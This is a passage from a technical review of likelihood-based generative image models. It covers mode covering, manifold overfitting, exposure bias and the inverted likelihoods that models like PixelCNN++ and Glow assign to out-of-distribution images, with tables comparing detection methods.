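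Meng and colleagues cite this work for the claim that flows behave badly on densities with high Lipschitz constants, but the theorem concerns the shape of the regions and the steepness of the map, not the steepness of the density. A flow can turn standard normal noise into a normal curve of width 0.01 with a constant of only 100, but it needs an infinite constant to produce two broad, gently sloping humps with zero density between them.

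The theorem also restricts some models more than others. In Cornish and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, a residual flow with 10 layers, each limited in how far it can stretch distances, visibly put probability outside the target, while a version with 100 layers put less there. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows*, a 2021 follow-up, bounds how closely a flow with such limits can match its target. But Cornish and colleagues acknowledge that most flows in use have no such limit. A mixture of logistic curves has none either, and it can leave a gap almost empty if it has a narrow curve for each side.

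The number of curves seems to matter more in practice. Meng and colleagues trained MADE, a small autoregressive network, on two datasets of ring-shaped points. Using six logistic curves per prediction instead of three improved the negative log-likelihood from 3.26 to 2.81 on one dataset and from 1.27 to 0.80 on the other. Cornish and colleagues' modified flow, which removes the topological restriction, scored the same as the ordinary flow on the first dataset (2.81) and slightly better on the second (1.74 against 1.80). Even with seven curves, MADE still had trouble with the two sides of the rings, as the geometry would predict, because the peaks of the second coordinate move fastest there.

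### Why maximum likelihood fills gaps

Meng and colleagues fitted three logistic curves to a one-dimensional distribution with ten separate peaks. The trained model assigned far too much density to the gaps between neighbouring peaks. They call this tendency mode covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

It follows from the lopsided penalties of maximum likelihood, and the ring puts numbers on them. Suppose that a model has a single normal curve, with centre $\mu$ and width $s$, for the second coordinate of the ring at $x_1 = 0$. Half the data lie near $-1$ and half near $1$, so their mean is 0 and their variance is almost exactly 1. The average log-density is

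$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) - \frac{1 + \mu^2}{2s^2},$$

which is largest at $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$, where it equals $-1.42$ nats. The fitted density is 0.40 at the centre of the ring and 0.24 on the ring itself. The best available fit therefore gives its highest density to points that never occur.

The alternative is to drop one peak and fit the other perfectly, with $\mu = 1$ and $s = 0.01$. The points near $-1$ are then 200 widths away and have log-likelihoods of about $-20{,}000$ nats each. The better fit at $1$ can't offset this, so the average falls to about $-10{,}000$. A logistic curve has heavier tails, which reduces the loss, but the average is still around $-180$.

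| Density for $x_2$ at $x_1 = 0$ | Average log-density on the data | Highest density |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution, two peaks | 2.5 nats | on the ring |
| One broad normal curve | −1.4 nats | in the empty centre |
| One narrow normal curve on the upper peak | about −10,000 nats | on the upper half of the ring |

With three curves for ten peaks, some curves have to stretch over several peaks and the gaps between them. In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues fitted eight logistic curves to a distribution with six peaks, so the model had enough curves. They considered it capable of a perfect fit, but training failed to find one, and they suspect optimisation or initialisation. Training can easily get stuck if two curves settle on the same peak while another straddles two peaks. One of the two curves sharing a peak would have to cross a gap to be useful, and the gap contains no data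 to pull it across.

The same thing could happen at a pixel on the edge of a tree, where the value might be about 40 (branch) or 200 (sky) but nothing in between. A single broad curve centred on 120 would give a higher probability to a grey that never occurs there than to either real colour. The steep-density account explains both a wrong value and its high score most clearly in this case.

It is unclear how often PixelCNN++, which uses about five curves per pixel, does this. The older PixelCNN doesn't use curves and can represent any number of peaks, yet its FID on CIFAR-10 is worse (65.93, against 54.25 for PixelCNN++). The two networks also differ in other ways, but the comparison makes it unlikely that having too few curves is the main reason for poor samples.

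### Manifold overfitting

Thin data can also mislead training when the model has all the flexibility it needs. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call the problem manifold overfitting, and their simplest example has only two possible values, $-1$ with probability 0.3 and $1$ with probability 0.7. The model puts a normal curve of width $\sigma$ on each value, with weights $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. For small $\sigma$, its average log-density is

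$$0.3\ln\lambda + 0.7\ln(1-\lambda) - \ln\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi).$$

The correct weight is $\lambda = 0.3$. A badly wrong weight of 0.8 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.58 nats, but the model can make up for this by dividing $\sigma$ by 1.8. It can keep shrinking $\sigma$, so the likelihood can grow without bound even if the weights stay wrong.

Their theorem extends this to any smooth distribution on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For any such distribution, whether or not it matches the data, some sequence of densities approaches it while growing to infinity everywhere on the surface and vanishing away from it. Testing on unseen images doesn't reveal the error, because any image on the surface also gets an enormous density. More data doesn't help either, unlike in ordinary overfitting.

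The theorem shows that a model with the wrong weights can have a huge likelihood, but not that training will choose those weights. At any fixed $\sigma$, the correct weights still give the highest likelihood. However, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found the problem in trained models. A variational autoencoder (a density model that generates data from a few hidden variables) gave the value $1$ a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7. Another type of density model, trained on points around a circle, found the circle but put its highest density at the top instead of on the right.

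Both models put much of their probability in roughly the right region and distributed it wrongly within that region. A model that had completely overfitted the manifold would generate only realistic images, though in the wrong proportions. Manifold overfitting is therefore a reason to doubt likelihood as a measure of fit, but it doesn't explain why a model generates smears far from any photograph.

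They propose compressing each image to 20 numbers with an autoencoder and fitting the density model to those. For autoregressive models, this improved FID on handwritten digits (from 98.7 to 72.0) and house numbers (168.3 to 60.1), but worsened it on clothing (72.7 to 76.0) and CIFAR-10 (162.6 to 186.9). They judged the samples from this two-step method better by eye and considered these FID scores unreliable. Even a clear improvement would be ambiguous, because a model that predicts 20 numbers also has far fewer chances to make an error than one that predicts 3,072.

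### Pixel values are whole numbers

The runaway likelihood occurs only with continuous data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues chose continuous output distributions in their comparisons partly so that manifold overfitting could occur. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and Hosseinzadeh later proved in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) that numerically unstable likelihoods are unavoidable for low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional space, but this result also concerns continuous densities.

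PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, so it gains almost nothing from extremely narrow curves. Once a logistic curve centred on the correct value has a width of 0.1, making it infinitely narrow would gain only another 0.019 bits. In a continuous model, each tenfold narrowing around an exactly known value gains 3.32 bits, without limit. For whole-number pixels, the log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, and with unlimited data and flexibility, the true distribution maximises it.

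This removes the infinite slopes from Meng and colleagues' first explanation, but the part about gaps still applies. A pixel limited to whole numbers can still have two separate ranges of plausible values, and a model with too few curves, or badly placed ones, will assign probability to the values between them.

### Real contexts and generated contexts

Their second cause, compounding errors, doesn't depend on steep densities at all. Suppose that at each colour value a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing something that no real image could have there. The probability that all 3,072 values come out clean is

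$$0.999^{3072} \approx 4.6\%.$$

The average image would contain about three bad values if a mistake left the error rate unchanged, but about 210 if the rate rose to 10 per cent after the first mistake.

The test likelihood registers almost none of this. Losing 0.1 per cent of the probability at each step costs 0.0014 bits per value, or 4.4 bits for a photograph that takes about 8,970. The later rise to 10 per cent costs nothing, because every context in a test photograph is real. The chain rule for KL divergence shows why:

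$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\,\big\|\,m(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

As before, $P$ is the true distribution and $m$ is the model. The right side sums the model's errors at each step, averaged over contexts drawn from $P$. A context that never occurs in a real image has zero weight, so the test likelihood doesn't measure how well the model predicts after its own mistakes have led to such a context. Swapping $P$ and $m$ gives the divergence that measures how much the model overrates its samples, and the errors are then averaged over contexts the model generated.

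Two models can have identical likelihoods on any set of real test photographs and still produce very different samples. This happens if both make the same predictions in every real context, including the 0.1 per cent probability of a bad value, but after a bad value the first model continues with a plausible image and the second outputs static. About 95 per cent of the second model's samples then contain a bad value, followed by static unless it is the last value in the image.

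A good enough likelihood guarantees a useful minimum probability of generating clean images. If all real images are clean, a model whose divergence from the true distribution is $K$ bits generates clean images with probability at least $2^{-K}$. A divergence of 4.4 bits gives the 4.6 per cent above. A divergence of 100 bits is only about 0.03 bits per dimension, but it lowers the guarantee to $2^{-100}$, which is too small to be useful.

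The ring offers the smallest example of a compounding error. If a smooth fit to the first coordinate puts a little probability beyond the edge, the model may draw $x_1 = 1.05$, five standard deviations outside the ring, where it has hardly any training data. If the network extrapolates from $x_1 = 1$, it will confidently place the second coordinate near 0. The true density at $(1.05, 0)$ is about 270,000 times lower than on the ring, but the model still assigns the second coordinate a high density, so only the first draw lowers the likelihood. Gap-filling and leakage can therefore cause an initial mistake that later predictions compound.

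### Exposure bias in recent image generators

The mismatch between real training contexts and generated sampling contexts is usually called exposure bias. Recent autoregressive image generators are a useful test case because they mostly predict codes instead of pixels. A tokenizer network first turns an image into, for example, 256 codes from a list of 1,024. The autoregressive model predicts the codes in order, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. The model outputs a separate probability for each code in the list, so the number of logistic curves no longer limits it. If exposure bias still harms the images, the harm doesn't depend on that limit.

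He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *REAR*, tested this with sequences in which a fixed share of the codes came from a real photograph and the model generated the rest. In one condition the real codes came first. In the other they were scattered at random among the generated ones, so mistakes entered the context early. For the same share of real codes, the scattered condition gave images further from the original, both in pixel values and in LPIPS, a distance based on the features of an image-recognition network. This held even when the scattered sequence had the lower perplexity, meaning that the model assigned it a higher likelihood.

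The result supports the idea that contaminated contexts do harm, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Both measures compare the output with the original photograph, so a realistic image that differs from it also scores badly. A block of real codes at the start also fixes the layout and gives the decoder a region it can reconstruct cleanly. Scattered real codes sit next to wrong ones, which could spoil the decoded image even if the model's predictions were no worse.

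He and colleagues also tested how well a standard model predicts codes when some of its context is wrong. They replaced 10 per cent of the codes with random ones in images the model had not trained on. Its top choice then matched the photograph at 8.3 per cent of positions, down from 11.8 per cent. Random codes probably disrupt prediction more than the model's own mistakes do, but the model clearly depends on a clean context.

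Most departures from the photograph's codes must be harmless, because even with an entirely real context the model's top choice matches the real code only 11.8 per cent of the time. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* by replacing varying shares of the context and letting the model finish the image. The results differed more from the original when more codes were replaced, or when the replacements were less similar to the original codes. Cats' faces gradually blurred, while dogs kept coherent legs under moderate changes before severe distortions appeared. When the context already contained generated codes, continuing with a different code from the photograph's gave images that fitted their class about as well as using the photograph's code, and sometimes better.

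The 0.1 per cent in the earlier calculation should therefore count only values that no plausible image could have in that context. That rate is much harder to measure than disagreement with a photograph, and none of these studies reports it. *VPG* (2026), which proposes a correction at sampling time, notes that the severity of exposure bias remains a separate research question.

Other recent work also finds that a better fit doesn't always produce better samples, which the chain rule allows. *RAE-AR* (2026) reports that normalising the tokens made them easier to model and sped up training, but didn't reliably improve the generated images. It attributes this to small deviations that grow during sampling, especially when each token is a long list of numbers. *VA-π* (2025) adds a term to the training objective for the divergence between what a model generates freely and what it predicts from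 real contexts. Both also train on corrupted contexts, as do He and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues. Researchers evidently take the problem seriously, but their shared diagnosis and remedy are weaker evidence than the controlled replacements.

### What a mistake does to the score

Compounding errors explain how a sample can end up far from any photograph, but they don't by themselves explain why it would have a high likelihood. Suppose the 0.1 per cent of misplaced probability covers 100 possible bad values equally. Each has a probability of one in 100,000, or 16.6 bits, compared with an average of 2.92 bits for a value in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The extra 14 bits from one bad value add less than 0.005 bits per dimension to the image's score.

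The mistake lowers the model's likelihood only once, because every later prediction is conditioned on the bad value. Under the true distribution, that one value makes the whole image impossible or nearly so. The model's likelihood for the image is therefore far higher than the true likelihood, but it need not be high compared with the likelihoods the model assigns to photographs.

A sample that goes wrong can end up more or less likely than an average photograph, depending on whether it drifts into smooth areas or into clutter. Suppose it goes wrong halfway, after 1,536 ordinary values that take 4,485 bits to encode. If the rest is a smooth smear at 1 bit per value, the total is about 6,020 bits, far fewer than for an average photograph. If the rest is clutter at 5 bits per value, the total is about 12,170 bits, far more than for an average photograph. The ring, the chain rule and exposure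 bias are consistent with both outcomes, so only measurements on a trained network's own samples can show which is typical.

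## Likelihoods measured on real, simple and generated images

Most published measurements are of images that the tested model did not generate. Dalal and colleagues scored several such sets with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. One set was SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. Another came from WGAN-GP, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, whose samples they considered visually indistinguishable from real photographs.

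| Images scored by PixelCNN++ | Bits per dimension | Bits for the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 0.008 | 25 |
| All white | 0.16 | 492 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.1 | 6,451 |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 2.92 | 8,970 |
| GAN samples | 6.52 | 20,029 |

A person ranking these images by how much they look like CIFAR-10 would put the test photographs first, then the GAN samples, the house numbers and the blank squares. The last three are in the opposite order when ranked by likelihood, with the blank squares highest and the GAN samples lowest.

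The GAN samples score closer to the 8 bits of white noise than to real photographs. Their score barely changed during training, even though the GAN's Inception score, an automatic measure of sample quality, kept rising. Dalal and colleagues don't identify the cause, but errors too small to see could be enough to produce these scores. If the network predicts a brightness of 128 for a pixel in a smooth area, using a logistic curve of width 0.5, the value 128 takes 1.1 bits and the value 131 takes 7.4. Few people would notice a difference of three brightness levels, but a GAN that makes such errors all over an image will score very poorly.

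### Using likelihood to reject foreign images

Dalal and colleagues also used the likelihood to test for out-of-distribution images, which come from a source other than the training set. They computed the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the score, in bits per dimension, over the training photographs. One version of the test accepts an image as CIFAR-10 if its score lies within two SDs of the mean, and a stricter version accepts it only within one SD. A third, one-sided version rejects only images that score more than two SDs worse than the mean. They compared these tests with a detector that fits Gaussians to the internal features of an image classifier.

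| Share accepted as CIFAR-10 | Within 2 SD | Within 1 SD | One-sided | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 92.5% | 68% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| GAN samples | 0% | 44.9% (an error) | 0% | 69.7% |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 44.9% | 100% | 37.3% |
| Blank squares, black or white | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| White noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

The 44.9 per cent for GAN samples cannot be right, because every image within one standard deviation is also within two. It may be a copy of the figure for house numbers.

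The one-sided test, the obvious way to use a likelihood, fails in both directions. It accepts every blank square and house number, and it rejects every GAN sample. The two-SD test rejects the blank squares because their likelihoods are too high, but it accepts house numbers almost as often as real CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier features do better, but they still accept more than a third of the house numbers. They also accept noticeably fewer GAN samples than real photographs, so the samples may not have been quite as good as they looked.

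The table also gives a rough idea of how much likelihood varies among photographs. House numbers average about 0.8 fewer bits per dimension than photographs, and slightly under half of them lie within one SD of the training mean. One SD must therefore be around 0.7 bits per dimension, or over 2,000 bits for a whole image. A generated image could score between about 2.2 and 3.6 bits per dimension and still be as likely as an ordinary photograph.

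### The same inversion in other models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that normalizing flows, variational autoencoders and the older PixelCNN assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs, as PixelCNN++ does. In their main experiments, they trained a reduced version of the flow Glow on one dataset, then scored unseen images from that dataset and from a different one with the same image size. They paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) with MNIST (handwritten digits).

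| Training set | Unseen images from the training source | Foreign images | The foreign images under a Glow trained on their own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 | 1.262 |

All scores are in bits per dimension. Histograms showed that the whole set of images from outside the training dataset shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images do not explain the result. Glow also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces when trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and than to ordinary photographs when trained on ImageNet. The effect goes only one way, as a Glow trained on house numbers assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers, and one trained on digits assigns lower likelihood to clothing than to digits.

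Constant images had the highest likelihoods, with plain grey at 0.589 bits per dimension under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Random noise had a very low likelihood, at 15.773 bits per dimension, almost twice the 8 bits needed to encode each dimension without a model. Glow therefore doesn't assign high likelihoods to all unfamiliar images.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The gap between house numbers and photographs was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Glow maps each image to noise, and the image's log-likelihood is the log-density of that noise plus a term for how much the map stretches volume there. The stretching term gave the house numbers their advantage, but house numbers still received higher likelihoods than photographs when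 Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version in which stretching is the same for every image.

Their own explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, with a similar average brightness but less variation around it. For the version with constant stretching, they approximated the average log-likelihood of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10 as

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

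Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and each $\alpha$ depends on the learned weights for one colour channel. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each channel, summed over all pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Squares are never negative, so the formula gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. It also predicts that moving every pixel towards mid-grey will raise an image's likelihood, and this happened with both datasets.

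The derivation makes strong assumptions. It approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image, and it ignores correlations between pixels, which turn out to matter a great deal.

### Image complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, scored twelve datasets with Glow and PixelCNN++. Two of the datasets separate variance from complexity: Noise, where every colour value is random and independent, and Constant, where each image is a single random colour. A given pixel has the same distribution in both, with a higher variance than in CIFAR-10 (85.3 per channel in the units above, against 59 to 68). Constant had the highest average likelihood of all the datasets and Noise the lowest, whereas both would have scored below photographs if the variance of single pixels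 determined the likelihood.

The two sets differ only in how their pixels vary together. Serrà and colleagues call this difference complexity and estimate it by the image's file size after lossless compression. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compression format, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

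These correlations cover images ranging from blank squares to static, and such a wide range makes a strong correlation easy to get. Among photographs, smaller PNG files don't always go with higher likelihoods. PNG files of CelebA faces and traffic signs tend to be smaller than those of CIFAR-10 images, which should give the faces and signs higher likelihoods, but PixelCNN++ usually gives them lower ones.

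They also ran a controlled experiment in which they replaced square blocks of a noise image with their averages, enlarging the blocks until the whole image was one colour. The likelihood rose at every step. They attribute this to falling complexity, but averaging also pulls every block towards mid-grey. With the largest blocks, the standard deviation of the brightness falls from about 74 to 2.3, so the experiment can't separate their explanation from that of Nalisnick and colleagues. The Constant images can separate the two explanations because their colours remain fully random.

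If complexity distorts the likelihood, a detector can try to subtract it. Serrà and colleagues score an image by

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 m(x)}{D} - L(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's likelihood, $D$ is the number of colour values and $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per colour value. A higher $S$ marks an image as more foreign. Suppose, with invented file sizes, that a house number takes 2.1 bits per value under the model and 2.6 in the compressed file. Its score is $2.1 - 2.6 = -0.5$. A photograph of a frog that takes 2.9 bits under the model and 4.2 in the file has a score of $-1.3$. The house number has the better likelihood, but the model beats the general-purpose compressor by a much smaller margin on it, so the corrected score ranks it as more foreign.

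A compressor implicitly assigns an image the probability $2^{-D L(x)}$, so $S$ is a log-likelihood ratio divided by $D$. Le Lan and Dinh recommend this kind of comparison.

The usual measure for such detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector that uses likelihood alone, this is the chance that a random foreign image gets a lower likelihood than a random image from the same source as the training data. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The figures below are for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, with file sizes from the compression format FLIF.

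| Foreign images | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colours | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The AUROC of 0.083 for house numbers means that they received a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs in about 92 per cent of pairs. Correcting for complexity almost fully reverses the order. If the likelihood measured only complexity, the corrected scores would separate the two sets no better than chance, so PixelCNN++ evidently learns something specific to CIFAR-10 that differences in complexity normally hide. Larger versions of Glow learn more of it. With PNG as the compressor, the corrected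 AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.765 for the smallest version to 0.950 for the largest.

The correction does little to help detect photographs of other things. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some classes of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so perfect separation isn't possible, but an AUROC of 0.535 is hardly better than guessing. Results also depend on the compressor. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC on house numbers of 0.787 with PNG and 0.965 with JPEG2000. A Glow trained on clothing had an AUROC on digits of 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

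### Texture that all photographs share

A related explanation is that a model trained on photographs mostly learns how neighbouring pixels behave, and this knowledge transfers to other images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, attribute a version of this explanation to Kirichenko and colleagues (2020), who argued that strong local correlations keep flows from capturing what an image shows. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports that Kirichenko and colleagues reduced the problem by changing which pixels a flow uses to transform the others. This suggests that the network's design contributes to the effect.

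A Glow model trained on images of animals and vehicles encodes images of house numbers at 2.389 bits per dimension, only 0.33 more than the 2.057 achieved by a Glow trained on house numbers. What the first model learned transfers well, evidently because edges, shadows and flat painted surfaces look much alike in both datasets.

If shared texture is the problem, a second model that captures only texture should help cancel it. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) trained an additional flow as this second model and used the ratio of the two likelihoods. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained their second model on randomly corrupted copies of the training images. According to Serrà and colleagues, the method of Ren and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.912 on house numbers when trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.997 on digits when trained on images of clothing.

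Using a likelihood ratio can also make a working detector fail. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox*, a flow trained on digits distinguished images of clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.979 using likelihood alone, but 0.087 using a likelihood ratio. The compressor correction also failed on this pair, with an AUROC of 0.341.

The effects of complexity and shared texture are hard to separate on these datasets, because images of house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs and also show similar surfaces. A fine checkerboard would be a better test, because it compresses to a very small size but photographs rarely contain anything like it.

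### Typicality tests

Nalisnick and colleagues responded to the inversion with a test based on typical sets, which treats a likelihood as suspicious if it is too high as well as if it is too low. The test takes a batch of $M$ images, which should all come from the same source, and accepts the batch if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log m(x_j) \;-\; H(m)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

$H(m)$ is the model's entropy, which they estimate by the average score of the training images. They draw many batches of the same size from photographs held back from training, compute the left-hand side for each, and set $\epsilon$ so that 99 per cent of these batches pass.

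The test is much more sensitive when it uses batches of images. If the likelihoods of single photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.7 bits per dimension, the average of 25 has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a difference of 0.8 between photographs and house numbers is easy to detect. With one image at a time, the test is much like the two-SD rule of Dalal and colleagues, which failed to flag most of the house numbers.

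Reported results for small batches vary widely. Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.420 on house numbers for batches of two. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* reports 0.887 for its entropy-based version, using a different flow. Nalisnick and colleagues observed that results for the same pair of datasets could differ drastically between models.

A more basic problem is that some foreign images have ordinary likelihoods. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.363 on CelebA faces, which is worse than guessing. The faces' likelihoods were usually closer to the training average than those of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can fail when the foreign source's typical set lies inside the model's. A test that uses only an image's likelihood can't distinguish a face from a frog if the model assigns both about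 the same likelihood.

### Low entropy or a wrong density

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity splits the average cost of foreign images into their own entropy and the mismatch between their source and the model. The Glow scores allow a rough calculation of both parts. Nobody knows the entropy of house numbers, but a Glow trained on them gives an upper estimate of 2.057 bits per dimension. House numbers are therefore intrinsically about 1.41 bits cheaper than photographs, which cost 3.464 under their own model. The CIFAR-10 model adds a mismatch penalty of 0.33 bits. The difference is

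$$1.407 - 0.332 = 1.075 \text{ bits per dimension},$$

which is exactly the advantage that Nalisnick and colleagues measured in 2018.

The penalty is about 1,020 bits for a whole image, but it would have to exceed 4,320 bits for house numbers to rank below photographs. According to Kim and colleagues, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the paradox to misestimation, meaning that the models get the density wrong. This is plausible here because a collection of animal and vehicle photographs contains practically no close-ups of house numbers, so the true penalty should be far higher than 1,020 bits. House numbers still rank above photographs after the penalty because they have low entropy, and misestimation explains why the penalty isn't larger.

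Correcting the error would barely improve the maximum likelihood objective. If the penalty is the same for every house number, the model assigns all house numbers together a probability of only about $2^{-1020}$, far too small to affect training or sampling. This fits Nalisnick and colleagues' observation that models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate anything like a house number.

Instead of entropy, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) use local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which images can vary near a given image. A flat image has few such directions, so the region around it can contain little probability even if the density there is high. Kim and colleagues describe the method as setting one threshold for likelihood and another for dimension. It could therefore reject a blank square for its low dimension, however high its likelihood.

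Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, take the opposite view to the misestimation account. They argue that density estimates are often accurate even for unusual images, and that the true density is itself hard to interpret. Their evidence comes from GANs. A GAN's generator $G$ turns a short random code $z$ into an image, and they compute the density of the image from the density of the code and how much the generator stretches volume around it:

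$$p(x) = p(z)\,\Big|\det\big(J^\top J\big)\Big|^{-1/2},$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the image changes with each number in the code. They then trained a second network to predict this density directly from pixels, so that they could score images that the GAN had not produced.

For handwritten digits, the images with the highest likelihood were all ones. People draw ones in much the same way, so images of ones are packed closely together, whereas images of loopy digits are spread out. It is therefore reasonable for a one to have a very high density, even if ones are no more common than other digits.

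Krusinga and colleagues then trained a GAN without any ones, and ones were still rated the most likely digits. With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 objects, the estimated density was also higher for ones than for most CIFAR-10 images. These two results cast doubt on the accuracy of the estimates, because the true density of ones is zero or close to it when the training set contains none. The second network was trained only on images from the GAN, so its scores for ones were extrapolations. The argument that the density is correct but unintuitive is convincing for the ordinary digits, but not for digits that the source never produces.

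Results from two flows also suggest that the model matters. Glow ranked clothing and digits in the wrong order, but the flow in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox*, using likelihood alone, ranks them correctly in 88 per cent of comparisons. The second experiment enlarged the images and copied the grey values into three colour channels, which complicates the comparison. If those changes don't explain the difference, the entropy of the data can't either, because that entropy is the same for both models.

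### The dispute since 2025

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) proposes a correction that raises the entropy of suspicious images before the flow model scores them. A separate image-recognition network compares each test image with stored training images and finds the highest similarity, $\lambda$. The method then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed strength, so images unlike the training set get more noise. Noise takes many bits to encode, so adding it lowers the likelihood of these images.

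| AUROC | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | FashionMNIST against MNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.991 |
| Typicality (entropy) | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.994 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.964 |
| Added noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
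| Noise without the image | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

The first dataset in each column is the training set. The added noise almost eliminates the inversion. However, the last two rows show that the method works slightly better when the flow is given only the noise, and that the similarity score does just as well without a flow. In these tests, the flow is little more than a computationally heavy way to measure how much noise the method has added. The results support the idea that entropy strongly affects likelihood, but they don't show that the flow can recognise foreign images once their entropy is higher.

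The paper therefore includes a test with deliberately poor similarity scores, drawn at random so that they separate the two sources with an AUROC of about 0.75. For a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, adding noise according to these scores raised the AUROC to 0.816, compared with using the scores alone. But the flow's likelihood without the noise reached 0.997 on this pair.

Kim and colleagues looked for the inversion in 47 tabular datasets of the kind used to detect fraud or disease. They trained a flow on normal records, then flagged any record with low likelihood. This test had an average AUROC of 0.858, the best of 14 methods, and they conclude that the inversion is rare in tables. They reason that most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that the columns are less correlated than neighbouring pixels.

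Their definition also makes the paradox rare. It requires that a large enough share of the rival methods beat the likelihood test, and that each of them does so by more than a set margin. A single rival that wins by less than that margin therefore rules out the paradox. On a yeast dataset, anomalies tended to get higher likelihoods than normal records, and seven of the 13 rivals beat the likelihood test, but the dataset didn't count because one of the seven won by only 0.0002. The high average AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the definition.

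They also trained flows on the features that recognition networks extract from images, instead of on pixels. The likelihood test beat six other neural-network methods on all five image collections, with an AUROC of 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features but only 0.584 on SVHN features. Krusinga and colleagues obtained more intuitive rankings from densities over a GAN's internal representations. Both results suggest that much of the paradox comes from measuring density in pixels, where fine texture accounts for most of the bits.

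Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that any improvement in the model would make likelihood a reliable detector. Whether an image is foreign depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{foreign})/p(x)$, and a density model supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, the training data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the foreign data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the training data gives the highest density to points near 0, and its likelihood detects foreign points with an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model, centred far below 0, always rates the smaller of two numbers as more likely and so reaches an AUROC of about 0.92, the highest possible for these data.

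The same conflict appeared in trained models. Among flows of different sizes, those that fitted CelebA faces better were not consistently better at recognising that CIFAR-10 images came from a different dataset. With Gaussians fitted to image features, detection improved steadily as the fit was made worse. The Diffusion Transformer, a more recent kind of image generator, also failed badly when its training loss was used as the detector.

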